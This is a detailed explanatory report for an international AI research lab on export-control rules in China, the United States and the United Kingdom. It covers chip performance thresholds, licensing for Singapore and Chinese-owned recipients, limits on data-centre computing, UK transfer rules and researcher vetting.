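Part of the draft already has legal effect. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in the ministry's online system before making them. According to Yicai Global, this covers sales of technology to foreign entities, licences for its use abroad, changes in who controls it, and exports already under way. The duty continues until the revised catalogue takes effect. The public comment period closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

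### What a Chinese researcher or partner could bring

Under the draft, a researcher who moves from Beijing to London can bring her general skills, her published work and any open weights without difficulty. Bringing unpublished files from her former institute could infringe its ownership and confidentiality rights, and if the files contain a restricted training method, it could also be an unlicensed export from China. The lab should ask new staff not to bring such files, which is good practice with recruits from any competitor.

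For a partner institute in China, the position under the draft would be roughly as follows:

| What the partner offers | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A published paper or weights already open to all | Outside the controls |
| API access to a closed model | Outside the controls |
| Work in a joint project that uses computing resources abroad | Possibly automatic licensing |
| A copy of a restricted closed model for the lab's servers | Licence needed |
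| An unpublished tool that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities | Licence needed if it meets the draft's description |
| Technology for using AI to generate malicious code | Export banned |

The last two rows are awkward for a safety lab because its researchers may test models for these abilities. A Chinese partner could run the tests in China and send only the results, but these might reveal controlled methods, so the partner would need to ask the ministry before sending more than summary scores.

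Developers often publish a model's weights but keep the training methods, data selection and engineering notes private. The exclusion for public technology clearly covers the published weights, but it does not clearly cover a developer's private explanation of how to train a similar model. A visit by the developer's engineers could therefore involve restricted technology even when anyone can download the model.

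Knowledge in a researcher's head is the most difficult case. The registration categories describe transactions between organisations, such as sales and licences, which suggests that ordinary employment is not the ministry's main concern. But advising a foreign lab in detail on a former employer's unpublished method could still transfer technology from China. New work that the researcher does in London is much safer under the catalogue, because the technology did not come from China. The Export Control Law's provision on Chinese citizens could apply to that work only if it involved an item controlled under that law.

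Other details of the draft are unsettled. The ranking test depends on who compiles the ranking, and a model's status under the test could change when a competitor improves. The easier licensing for joint research covers projects that use foreign resources, but it is unclear whether that includes projects a foreign lab leads and pays for. The ministry also promises easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so treatment may depend on whether the host country is a member.

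Moving a Chinese team to Singapore does not necessarily free it from these problems. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities prohibited the deal in April 2026 under the rules on foreign investment, and 荣 reports that Manus abandoned it in August. That was a takeover rather than a research project, but a lab faces a similar risk if it wants to buy a Chinese-founded start-up or hire its whole team along with its code.

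For an ordinary collaboration, the agreement can require the Chinese partner to confirm that each transfer is public, registered or licensed, and to provide the registration or licence number. The lab should also decide where to receive the material. A Chinese file sent to the San Francisco office becomes subject to the EAR on arrival, so sending it on to London is a US export. Having the partner send it directly to London avoids that export.

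## Getting AI chips and rented computing power to each site

A lab in London can usually order AI servers without a US licence, but since 19 November 2026 a lab founded in Singapore has needed one. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on how powerful the chips are, and on where they are going or where the organisation that will own or use them has its headquarters. Staff nationality has little effect, although it matters a lot for technology and source code.

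### How powerful a chip has to be

ECCN 3A090 covers the chips themselves, and ECCN 4A090 covers servers and other computers that contain them. BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies, such as 16 bits. The formula includes a 2 because each step consists of two operations. Chipmakers' data sheets usually count both operations, so a buyer can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length.

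For example, Nvidia advertises its H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H200 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so both give the same TPP. If they differed, the higher figure would count. The fastest version of the older H100 also has a TPP of 15,832, because the H200 mainly improved the memory.

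The entry also uses a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could get around the TPP limit by combining many small, efficient chips. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
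| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold in the first row. Nvidia's L4, a small card for running models cheaply, has a TPP of only about 1,940. But its chip measures about 294 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 6.6, enough to meet the second row. A lab therefore can't assume that a modest card is uncontrolled.

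Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This exempts most gaming cards, but the fastest exceed 4,800. BIS has had licence exceptions for these, and a lab ordering workstations for Singapore should ask its supplier whether one applies there.

The thresholds date from October 2023, when BIS released three rules updating its 2022 controls, according to the National Law Review. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no change to them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory to the entry as 3A090.c, but a lab normally buys that memory already built into a GPU.

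A lab can rarely avoid US controls by buying from a British or Taiwanese chip designer, because BIS kept the worldwide scope of its direct product rule for advanced computing, according to Morrison Foerster.

### What a shipment to each site needs

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that the chips may end up with someone the United States would have refused. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:4 covers countries that concern BIS because of missile technology, including much of the Middle East.

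The United Kingdom, France, Germany and the Netherlands are in none of these groups. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement formally covered them until November, but BIS did not enforce it.

The table shows what a supplier needs to deliver one server with eight H200s, assuming that nobody involved is on a restricted-party list.

| Recipient | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A lab in San Francisco buying from a US supplier | No, because nothing leaves the country |
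| A lab in London | No |
| A lab in Paris, Berlin or Amsterdam | No |
| A locally founded lab in Singapore | Yes |
| An American company's office in Singapore | No, if the supplier meets the reporting conditions |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in London, Paris or Singapore | Yes |

The requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries. If an American company's Singapore office gives its old servers to a local lab, the gift needs a licence even though the servers stay in the same city. A Singaporean dealer's sale of second-hand chips to the lab needs one too. Chips that the lab already owned on 19 November can generally stay where they are, as long as their user and use do not change.

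Shipments already on their way that day may qualify for a 30-day savings clause, according to Morrison Foerster. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get licences. This seems to be a misreading, because the 90 days in BIS's text apply to data centres already serving certain customers.

The supplier normally applies for the export licence, and the lab provides information about its owners, users and security. A lab opening in Singapore should sign its chip order months before it needs the hardware and should not pay in full until the supplier has the licence. Renting servers elsewhere would let its researchers start work in the meantime.

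The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements, or a lower status in the US export control system.

Britain and most EU countries look much less likely to be added than another Southeast Asian country, because they are close US partners and the diversion cases behind the rule are mostly Asian. But BIS's summary of the power includes no exemption for allies. Chips already delivered are safer than an order for next year, so a lab that expects to need a large cluster has some reason to buy early, even in London.

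### Which organisations count as American

The exclusion for American companies covers the five newly listed countries. According to BIS's summary, it applies to chips destined for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering qualifying "ultimate consignees or end users", meaning the organisations that finally receive or use the chips. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must report the transactions.

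The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, says that the reporting rules are in section 743.10 of the EAR and that the first monthly cycle began on 1 December 2026. Whoever sends the chips must file the reports, but the supplier will probably ask the lab for the details.

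A branch of a Californian lab qualifies for the exclusion because it is part of a company headquartered in the United States. A separately incorporated Singaporean subsidiary also qualifies if its ultimate parent is in California. If the parent sells the subsidiary to a Japanese company, the exclusion stops applying to new chips, and the sale may need to be checked for transfers of chips the subsidiary already has.

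**A lab founded in Singapore** does not qualify for the exclusion, even if its founders, staff and donors are all American, because the exclusion depends on where the headquarters is. A donor that gives money without controlling the lab is not its parent. It is less clear whether an American foundation that appoints the board of a Singaporean charity counts as the charity's parent, because charities have no shareholders.

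The lab could move its headquarters to the United States to qualify for the exclusion. A postal address in Delaware probably would not be enough, since "headquartered" suggests the place where people run the organisation. A lab organised under US law would also become a US person, so the restrictions in section 744.6 would apply to the organisation itself.

Governments sometimes create a research body by treaty, as European states did with the physics laboratory CERN. Such a body has member states but no parent company. If its seat is in Singapore, it does not qualify on any natural reading, even if the United States is a member. If its seat is in Washington and it opens a Singapore site, it meets the headquarters test, but BIS's summary uses the word "companies", and it is unclear whether an intergovernmental body counts as one.

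A treaty may give the organisation immunity from the host country's courts, but its American supplier still needs a licence from BIS and will refuse to ship chips without one. Governments that want such a lab in Singapore should therefore settle chip supply with the US government before they sign the agreement to host it. A US commitment in the treaty itself would be ideal, but a written answer or a broad licence from BIS would take less time.

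### Renting instead of buying

A Singaporean lab that cannot get chips quickly can rent them. The new licence requirement applies to sending chips to or within the five countries, and a lab that logs in to servers in London or Virginia receives no chip. Under BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing, the provider does not export anything to the lab either. The November rule restricts remote access for customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, so it should not affect ordinary Singaporean customers.

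The lab can also rent in Singapore from an American cloud company, which can import chips under the exclusion. This seems straightforward if the company serves many customers from the same data centre. The case for the exclusion would be weaker if the company built a cluster for one Singaporean lab's exclusive use, because BIS might then regard the lab as the end user. Morrison Foerster's phrase "consignees or end users" may mean that the cloud company can qualify alone, but neither the lab nor the cloud company should make a ten-year commitment on that basis without asking BIS.

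A Singaporean cloud company needs licences for its own chips, so the rule gives its American competitors an advantage and may raise local prices. The lab may also have less choice about where it stores its data and weights. Uploading closed weights of US origin to a foreign server is still an export or reexport. Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

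Labs in London or Paris can buy or rent chips. For them, the November rule mainly affects what they let Chinese partners do with their clusters.

### Chips for Chinese-owned organisations outside China

A separate, older rule applies when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule covers every destination outside the United States, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in London needs a licence for chips that a British lab there can buy without one. It has no minimum quantity, so it applies even to a single H200.

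The law firm Crowell & Moring dates this requirement to 17 November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved part of it into another section of the EAR, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters disagreed about whether the older requirement had lapsed too. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors.

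BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied all along. It also said that the guidance does not require genuine data centre operators acting consistently with the EAR to stop using or servicing their existing chips, until BIS says otherwise. Crowell & Moring advise exporters to investigate who ultimately owns a customer, because a subsidiary's name and address may not reveal a Chinese parent.

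Recipients in China itself may be able to get a licence for some chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going from the United States to China and Macau, provided they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists strict conditions, including third-party testing in the United States, proof of sufficient American supply, and safeguards on remote access.

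With a licence, a Chinese institute could therefore run its share of a joint experiment on H200s in Beijing. The lab would then not need to give the institute a large allocation of computing power in London. The American supplier would have to meet all the conditions, and the lab would have to check the separate rules on closed weights before putting any on the Chinese cluster.

### The 12,000,000 TPP limit for data centres

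Section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added in November, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the sender knows they are for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to organisations whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case. The section excludes commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, but this exclusion will rarely help a research lab.

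BIS's text applies the restriction to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as applying to those in embargoed countries. A data centre in London or Paris can therefore need a licence. The section covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, such as those in a San Francisco data centre. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers".

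The limit sounds enormous, but it amounts to quite a small cluster by the standards of AI companies:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Together, 757 H100 chips provide 11,984,824 TPP, and 758 provide 12,000,656. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the limit unless BIS raises it.

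Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives a theoretical speed of 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training runs might achieve 40% of that speed, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, a Chinese customer could complete the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about 12 days. A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which BIS's abandoned entry for model weights applied, would take more than ten years.

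The limit is well below what a company needs to train a leading model from scratch, but high enough that most academic projects stay under it. BIS presumably set it low because customers can rent from several places. The limit also matters for running and fine-tuning existing models, which take far less computing power than training them.

TPP measures speed, not total use. Read literally, the section allows a Chinese customer to use 700 H100s all year but not 800 for one afternoon. BIS may have chosen this measure because a supplier can count chips before shipping them but cannot predict how many hours each customer will use. The measure is awkward for a research lab that shares one cluster among many projects.

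The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A lab whose London and Paris clusters share one scheduler could therefore have to count them together, while clusters with separate queues and storage probably would not be linked. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

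A lab also cannot rely on the 10% and 25% limits on American content to avoid the section. According to Morrison Foerster, those limits do not apply when someone in the supply chain knows the chips are for a prohibited use, even if a European company has built them into its own server.

### Who has to get the licence

The supplier needs the licence if it knows about the Chinese customer when it ships the chips. If the customer arrives later, the lab can be responsible for obtaining one. BIS says the data centre's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence when the centre starts to provide computing power above the limit. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the party holding the chips had no part in the original purchase.

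For example, a British lab might buy 3,000 H100s for its own research and two years later give a Chinese institute 1,000 of them for a joint project. The chips don't move, but the change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the British lab needs a licence from BIS. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand from a French university.

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership and control. A lab should therefore expect its supplier to ask in advance who will use the cluster and to want a contractual promise that no D:5 or Macau organisation will get more than the limit. A cloud provider will ask similar questions because the section covers indirect access, such as an institute using the provider's chips through a lab's rented account.

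Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, a deadline Gayed gives as 17 February 2027. BIS says they "must obtain" the licence by then, so a pending application may not be enough. If BIS has not replied, a lab in this position should reduce the Chinese allocation below the limit before the deadline.

### When a Chinese researcher or institute uses the cluster

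As at a US site, an employee's Chinese citizenship triggers neither rule, so she can use all 3,000 GPUs in London for the lab's own work. This changes only if she is working for somebody else, secretly or openly, for instance by running jobs for a start-up in Shenzhen that she part-owns.

When a Chinese university seconds a researcher to the lab, it pays the salary and expects the researcher back, so the work may benefit both organisations. If the researcher joins a project that the lab designed and directs, the computing power is probably for the lab. If the university chose the project and will take the model home, the computing power is at least partly for the university, which has its headquarters in China.

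Even then, the lab needs a licence under section 744.24 only if the university gets access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, which one visitor seldom needs at once. The lab can give secondees a fixed quota well below the limit, and state in the secondment agreement whose project it is and who may keep the results. If the university is on the Entity List, the lab should get advice before it shares anything else, because the Entity List restrictions are separate and have no computing threshold.

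The clearest case is a Chinese institute that is a member of the lab, chooses its own projects and has a reserved share of the cluster. It is a Chinese organisation receiving computing power. BIS's summary refers to "companies", but its explanation of the new section refers to any "entity", so a public institute should assume that it counts.

Suppose the lab has 4,000 H100s in London and divides them among its member institutes:

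| Allocation | Chips | TPP | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese institute with 15% | 600 | 9,499,200 | No |
| One Chinese institute with 20% | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| Two Chinese institutes with 10% each | 800 in total | 12,665,600 in total | Yes, if BIS adds them together |
| One Chinese institute with 15%, after the lab replaces every H100 with a B200 | 600 | 21,600,000 | Yes |

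The third row is uncertain. Morrison Foerster describe the limit as an aggregate figure for access by "companies", which suggests that the lab should add its Chinese members together. But BIS's own explanation and Wiley's summary refer to "an entity". Adding the members together is safer until BIS says otherwise.

The last row is the easiest to miss because the agreement with the institute would not have changed. A lab should write allocations as a fixed maximum TPP, not as a percentage of the cluster. It should also stop the scheduler from assigning idle machines to the institute at night, because that could take the institute over the limit for a few hours.

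If the institute owns chips and houses them at the lab, the data centre limit does not protect it. The older rule on headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau applies even to a single chip. The same could be true if the lab leases particular servers to the institute and gives it physical control of them. Remote access to machines that the lab owns and runs is much safer.

A treaty organisation with its seat in Geneva or London does not have Chinese headquarters merely because China is one of twenty members, so its central research programme should fall outside both rules. The allocation it reserves for a Chinese national institute would still be covered.

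### Objections to the rule

The most unusual complaint about the rule is that BIS did not write it. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the text. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it under its own authority, but it is harder to predict how BIS's licensing officers will interpret it.

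BIS also brought the rule into force without first asking for public comments. Johnson reports that it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do so. There was a reason for secrecy, since advance notice might have prompted buyers to rush chips into Singapore. But it also meant that nobody outside government could point out problems, such as the treatment of shared research clusters, before the rule took effect.

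Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments "significant but contestable". Wiley says that, before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have needed a licence. But BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

The objection is strongest for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. If a data centre lawfully obtained its chips in 2024 and continues the same service, it is hard to find a new export or transfer that needs a licence. BIS may recognise this difficulty, because it threatens these operators with "future export restrictions" instead of saying that they will be breaking the law. That threat is still a good reason to comply for a lab that needs to buy more chips every year.

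Gayed, who recommends Nvidia's shares in the same article, defends the rule as deregulation because it formally ends a system that set national limits on chips for more than 120 countries. How well this argument holds depends on where a lab is. A London lab has lost a licence requirement that BIS never enforced. In October a Singaporean lab could in practice buy chips freely, but it now needs a licence that its American competitors do not.

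There is evidence of chip diversion through Singapore. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Democrats in the House of Representatives are seeking records on how officials handled an investigation of chip diversion. The case supports checks on Singaporean buyers, but a licence requirement based on headquarters location is a blunt check because it treats a public research institute like an unknown reseller.

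### What could change in 2027

Anyone, including foreign organisations, can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. The rule stays in force in the meantime, and BIS does not have to change it. Morrison Foerster singles out the 12,000,000 TPP limit and the method of adding up linked data centres as subjects for comments. An international lab could also ask BIS whether a treaty body can use the American exclusion, how to count secondees, and whether a fixed quota is enough to keep a shared cluster below the limit.

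The Remote Access Security Act, the bill in Congress closest to this subject, would give BIS clear authority over remote access itself. BIS would no longer need to identify a new export or transfer of chips, which would answer the main legal objection to controlling existing data centres. It could then also regulate smaller amounts of rented computing power or customers from other countries. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

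## The United Kingdom: transfers abroad, end-use controls and researcher vetting

A London lab can show controlled technology to a colleague of any nationality without a UK export licence, as long as the colleague is in the country and the technology is not meant for weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The government confirms in *Export controls applying to academic research* that a recipient's nationality does not affect whether export controls apply, and that the UK has no "deemed exports". A Chinese engineer could therefore read British process notes for gate-all-around chips in London, but the lab would need a UK licence before the notes went abroad.

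The rules come mainly from two laws. The Export Control Order 2008 covers military items and transfers of technology, and a dual-use regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU contains most of the civilian control list. Northern Ireland applies the EU's newer dual-use regulation instead, so some details differ there. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) handles licences. Exporting controlled items without a licence is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, and one of the 2026 *Notices to exporters* concerns a director who went to prison for an illegal export.

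### Technology meant for weapons of mass destruction

Article 10 of *The Export Control Order 2008* restricts some transfers of software and technology within the UK. It applies if the person making the transfer knows that the software or technology is intended for WMD purposes, or has been told by the government that it may be. For the restriction to apply, they must also know, or have been told by the government, that it may be used outside the UK.

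Suspicion alone does not trigger article 10, but it does trigger the controls on exports. The government's *Export controls* tells exporters not to send any item abroad if they suspect a WMD use. A lab that suspects a visitor should still stop sharing and ask ECJU, because one more conversation could turn suspicion into awareness.

Teaching can count as a transfer, according to Northeastern University London's *Export Control Guidance* (2025). "WMD purposes" has a wide legal meaning that includes detecting and identifying chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the rule can cover defensive work. A safety team that tests whether models can help make nerve agents should be careful about sharing unpublished methods with a visitor who plans to use them in a detection project abroad.

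The lab cannot use open general export licences, the standing permissions that cover many routine exports, for these transfers. It has to apply to ECJU and describe the activity, the end users and the purpose, as the government explains in *End use controls applying to WMD related items including technical help*.

It is less clear whether published information is exempt. The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* tells staff that WMD controls always override the exemptions for public information and basic research. But article 12 of *The Export Control Order 2008*, which covers non-electronic WMD transfers abroad, is subject to the public-information exception in article 18. The university's advice may therefore be stricter than the law, but it is sensible for a lab to follow.

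### What counts as sending technology abroad

Whether a transfer leaves the UK depends on the location of the intended recipient, not the server. The examples below assume the files contain controlled technology, and most come from the government's guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology*.

| What happens | Transfer abroad? |
|---|---|
| An engineer in London emails the files to Paris | Yes, to France |
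| An email between two London colleagues passes through a foreign server | No |
| The lab stores the files in Iceland, but only staff in the UK can open them | No |
| An employee on a business trip opens the files on the company intranet | Yes, even if nobody else sees them |
| A visitor flies home with the files on a laptop | Yes |
| Someone shares a screen showing the files with a colleague in Singapore | Yes, to Singapore |
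| A help desk abroad sees the files while fixing a laptop | Yes |
| A cloud company's foreign engineers maintain servers that hold protected files | No, because they are not the intended recipients |

Encryption does not remove the need for a licence in the UK, although it can under the American rules. It does help to show that a cloud company's staff are not intended recipients.

For a phone or video call, the lab has to know where each participant is at the time. Speech on a call counts as a transfer if someone reads out a controlled document or describes it closely enough to have the same effect, but a more general discussion of the work does not. Face-to-face conversation is less restricted, because the UK controls non-electronic transfers mainly when they serve WMD purposes. A researcher can therefore discuss a controlled method from memory at a foreign conference more easily than she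 can email her notes there.

An international lab could overlook the rule on who manages access. If a London researcher uploads controlled files to a server and someone in San Francisco decides who may open them, the upload is a transfer to the United States. Having someone in London decide instead avoids this.

Foreign technology can also need a UK licence. A visitor who brings controlled files from Tokyo to London and later takes them home is exporting them from the UK, and may need someone else to apply for the licence.

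### AI chips, models and code on the UK list

The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which sets out the law as of 16 December 2025, covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It has no entry for model weights or training code as such.

The UK added its national controls on semiconductor and quantum technology in April 2024, under the codes PL9013 to PL9015 (*NTE 2024/04*, 2024). In December 2025 it moved them into new "500 series" entries, so a compliance file that still refers to PL9013 needs updating. The change was made partly so that Great Britain and Northern Ireland would use the same codes (*NTE 2025/30*, 2025).

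| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A501.a.16 | Chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more |
| 4A507 | Computers and components that contain those chips |
| 3E505 | Technology for developing or producing gate-all-around chips |
| 4A506 | Quantum computers above set sizes and accuracies, and some of their components |

The government aimed the chip entry at processors "most suitable for AI training", according to Strong & Herd's *NTE 2025/06* (2025), a copy of an official notice. The UK calculates TPP in the same way as the United States, but sets a higher threshold than the American 4,800 and does not use performance density. Nvidia's H200 is well over the UK threshold, but the small L4, which the United States controls, is below it.

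A chip reaches the British threshold of 6,000 at 375 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (375 × 16). The control list's example gives 300 trillion, but that comes to only 4,800 under the list's formula (300 × 16). A lab checking a borderline chip should use the formula.

UK controls on related technology are broader than the American ones in one respect. Entry 4E001.a covers technology for using the computers in 4A507, as well as for developing and producing them. A general note limits this to information peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. Ordinary instructions for running a cluster should therefore not need an export licence, but a chipmaker's unpublished tuning notes might.

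The term "neural computers" in entry 4A004 is also easy to misread. It covers hardware that can adjust the strength of its own connections, not a neural network running on ordinary chips.

**Cyber models** are the most likely exception to the general freedom to export AI software. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which broadly means programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. The entry probably doesn't cover a general coding model, but it could cover a version that a lab has fine-tuned to write such programs.

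Weights could be controlled under 4E001.c even if, as the lab might argue, they contain no instructions and so are not software. That entry covers technology for developing intrusion software, and British law defines technology to include algorithms and tables. There are exclusions for disclosing vulnerabilities to the people who can fix them and for responding to cyber incidents. These would cover a bug report to a foreign software company more easily than a copy of the model that found the bug.

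The American debate about whether model weights are object code matters less in Britain, because sharing them within the country is unrestricted in either case and the rules on sending items abroad cover both software and technology.

The closest official example to a hosted model is a company that lets people use controlled flight-control design software on its intranet. The government says that using the software needs no licence, but receiving the resulting data abroad may need one if the data contains controlled technology. By the same reasoning, someone in Beijing can use a model hosted in London without receiving the model itself, but the lab still has to consider whether the model's answers contain controlled technology.

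### Publishing and basic research

Controls do not apply to technology already in the public domain. The test is much like the American one for published material, so open weights pass it, but Britain is stricter about unpublished papers. A paper containing controlled technology is not in the public domain until it is published, even if the author intends to publish it, so sending it abroad for review needs a licence.

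Basic scientific research is also exempt. The legal definition covers work done "principally" to learn about fundamental principles and not "primarily" for a practical aim. In its academic guidance, the government uses a stricter test: the work must be done solely to gain knowledge and must not address a specific technical problem. The government suggests looking at technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale from basic idea to working product, and says that work at levels 1 to 3 is more likely to qualify.

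A study of how neural networks represent numbers would probably meet either test. A project to make one company's safeguards harder to bypass addresses a specific problem, so the lab should not rely on the exemption. The exemption makes no practical difference to most AI research because the technology is not on the control list, but it matters for chip design, quantum computing and offensive cyber work.

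### End-use controls and licences

Besides the WMD controls, Britain has a military end-use control that can apply to unlisted items going to certain destinations, which have included China since 2022. A lab planning to send closed weights to a Chinese university with a defence laboratory should find out which department will receive them, and stop the transfer if ECJU tells it a licence is needed.

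A newer control covers goods and related technology that reach sanctioned countries through other places. According to Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces sanctions end-use controls* (2026), an exporter needs a licence once the government has told it about the risk of diversion. Skadden's *UK Introduces Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026) dates the change to 13 May 2026.

Sending listed items to allies has become easier. In June 2026, ECJU combined two open licences into a single Dual-Use OGEL covering EU countries, the United States, Japan and others (Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new open general export licence for dual-use items*). It also covers Singapore and South Korea, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated dual-use open general export licence*. It does not cover China. Under the licence, a London lab could share many listed files with offices in Paris, San Francisco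 and Singapore without an individual application, provided it checks that the licence covers each item, meets the conditions and keeps records for ECJU's inspectors.

Two changes in autumn 2026 make classification harder. On 12 October, ECJU paused the service that told exporters which list entry, if any, covered their item. On 3 November, the government laid regulations before Parliament to amend the control lists, the lists of countries and one of the older open licences. These were due to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' repost of the official *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). A lab should check any threshold from the December 2025 list against the amended text.

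### The Academic Technology Approval Scheme

Britain's nearest equivalent to nationality screening is the Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which applies before a researcher gets a visa. It vets foreign students and researchers whose work could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology.

The scheme began with postgraduate students in 2007 and expanded to researchers in May 2021. It covers research jobs at PhD level or above in listed subjects, including computer science, artificial intelligence and much of engineering, physics and materials science. Whether a job needs clearance depends on its duties and official occupation code, so a researcher developing new training methods may need it, while an office IT administrator ordinarily does not.

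The exemption covers citizens of the EU, the rest of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not citizens of China, India or Russia.

ATAS also covers private labs, because the requirement depends on the visa and not on the type of employer. A company that sponsors someone for a Skilled Worker visa has to consider ATAS just as a university does. The scheme has not applied to the Global Talent visa, which many senior researchers use and which needs no sponsoring employer. It also does not cover people with permanent residence in Britain.

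Staff of an international lab created by treaty might not need a certificate. The lab's agreement with the British government could exempt them from immigration control, so they would not make a visa application that requires one. The government could still insist on similar vetting as a condition of hosting the lab, and the two sides should settle this before recruitment starts.

Applications are free. The Foreign Office has generally told applicants to allow two to six weeks, with the longest waits from April to September, and difficult cases can take longer. A certificate relates to particular research, so the lab should check whether someone needs a new one before moving them to a different project.

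The Foreign Office turned down 1,104 Chinese scientists and postgraduates in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016, according to figures reported in the press in 2023. Part of the rise probably reflects the scheme's expansion, since in 2016 it did not cover advanced conventional military technology or employed researchers. Calculating a refusal rate would also require the number of Chinese applicants. Even so, a lab hiring from China should treat refusal as a real possibility.

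ATAS and export licensing are separate, so a researcher with a certificate still needs a licence to take listed technology abroad.

### When a partnership counts as an acquisition

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review and, if necessary, block deals that give someone control over a British company or asset. Assets include information and techniques with economic value, so the Act can cover model weights, source code and trade secrets that are not on any export control list. A partner can gain control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, even if the lab still owns it.

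The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act was of this kind. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. A London lab could face a similar review if it gave a Chinese institute a copy of its closed weights with permission to use and modify them. An employee who uses the same weights under the lab's direction would not normally acquire any rights in them.

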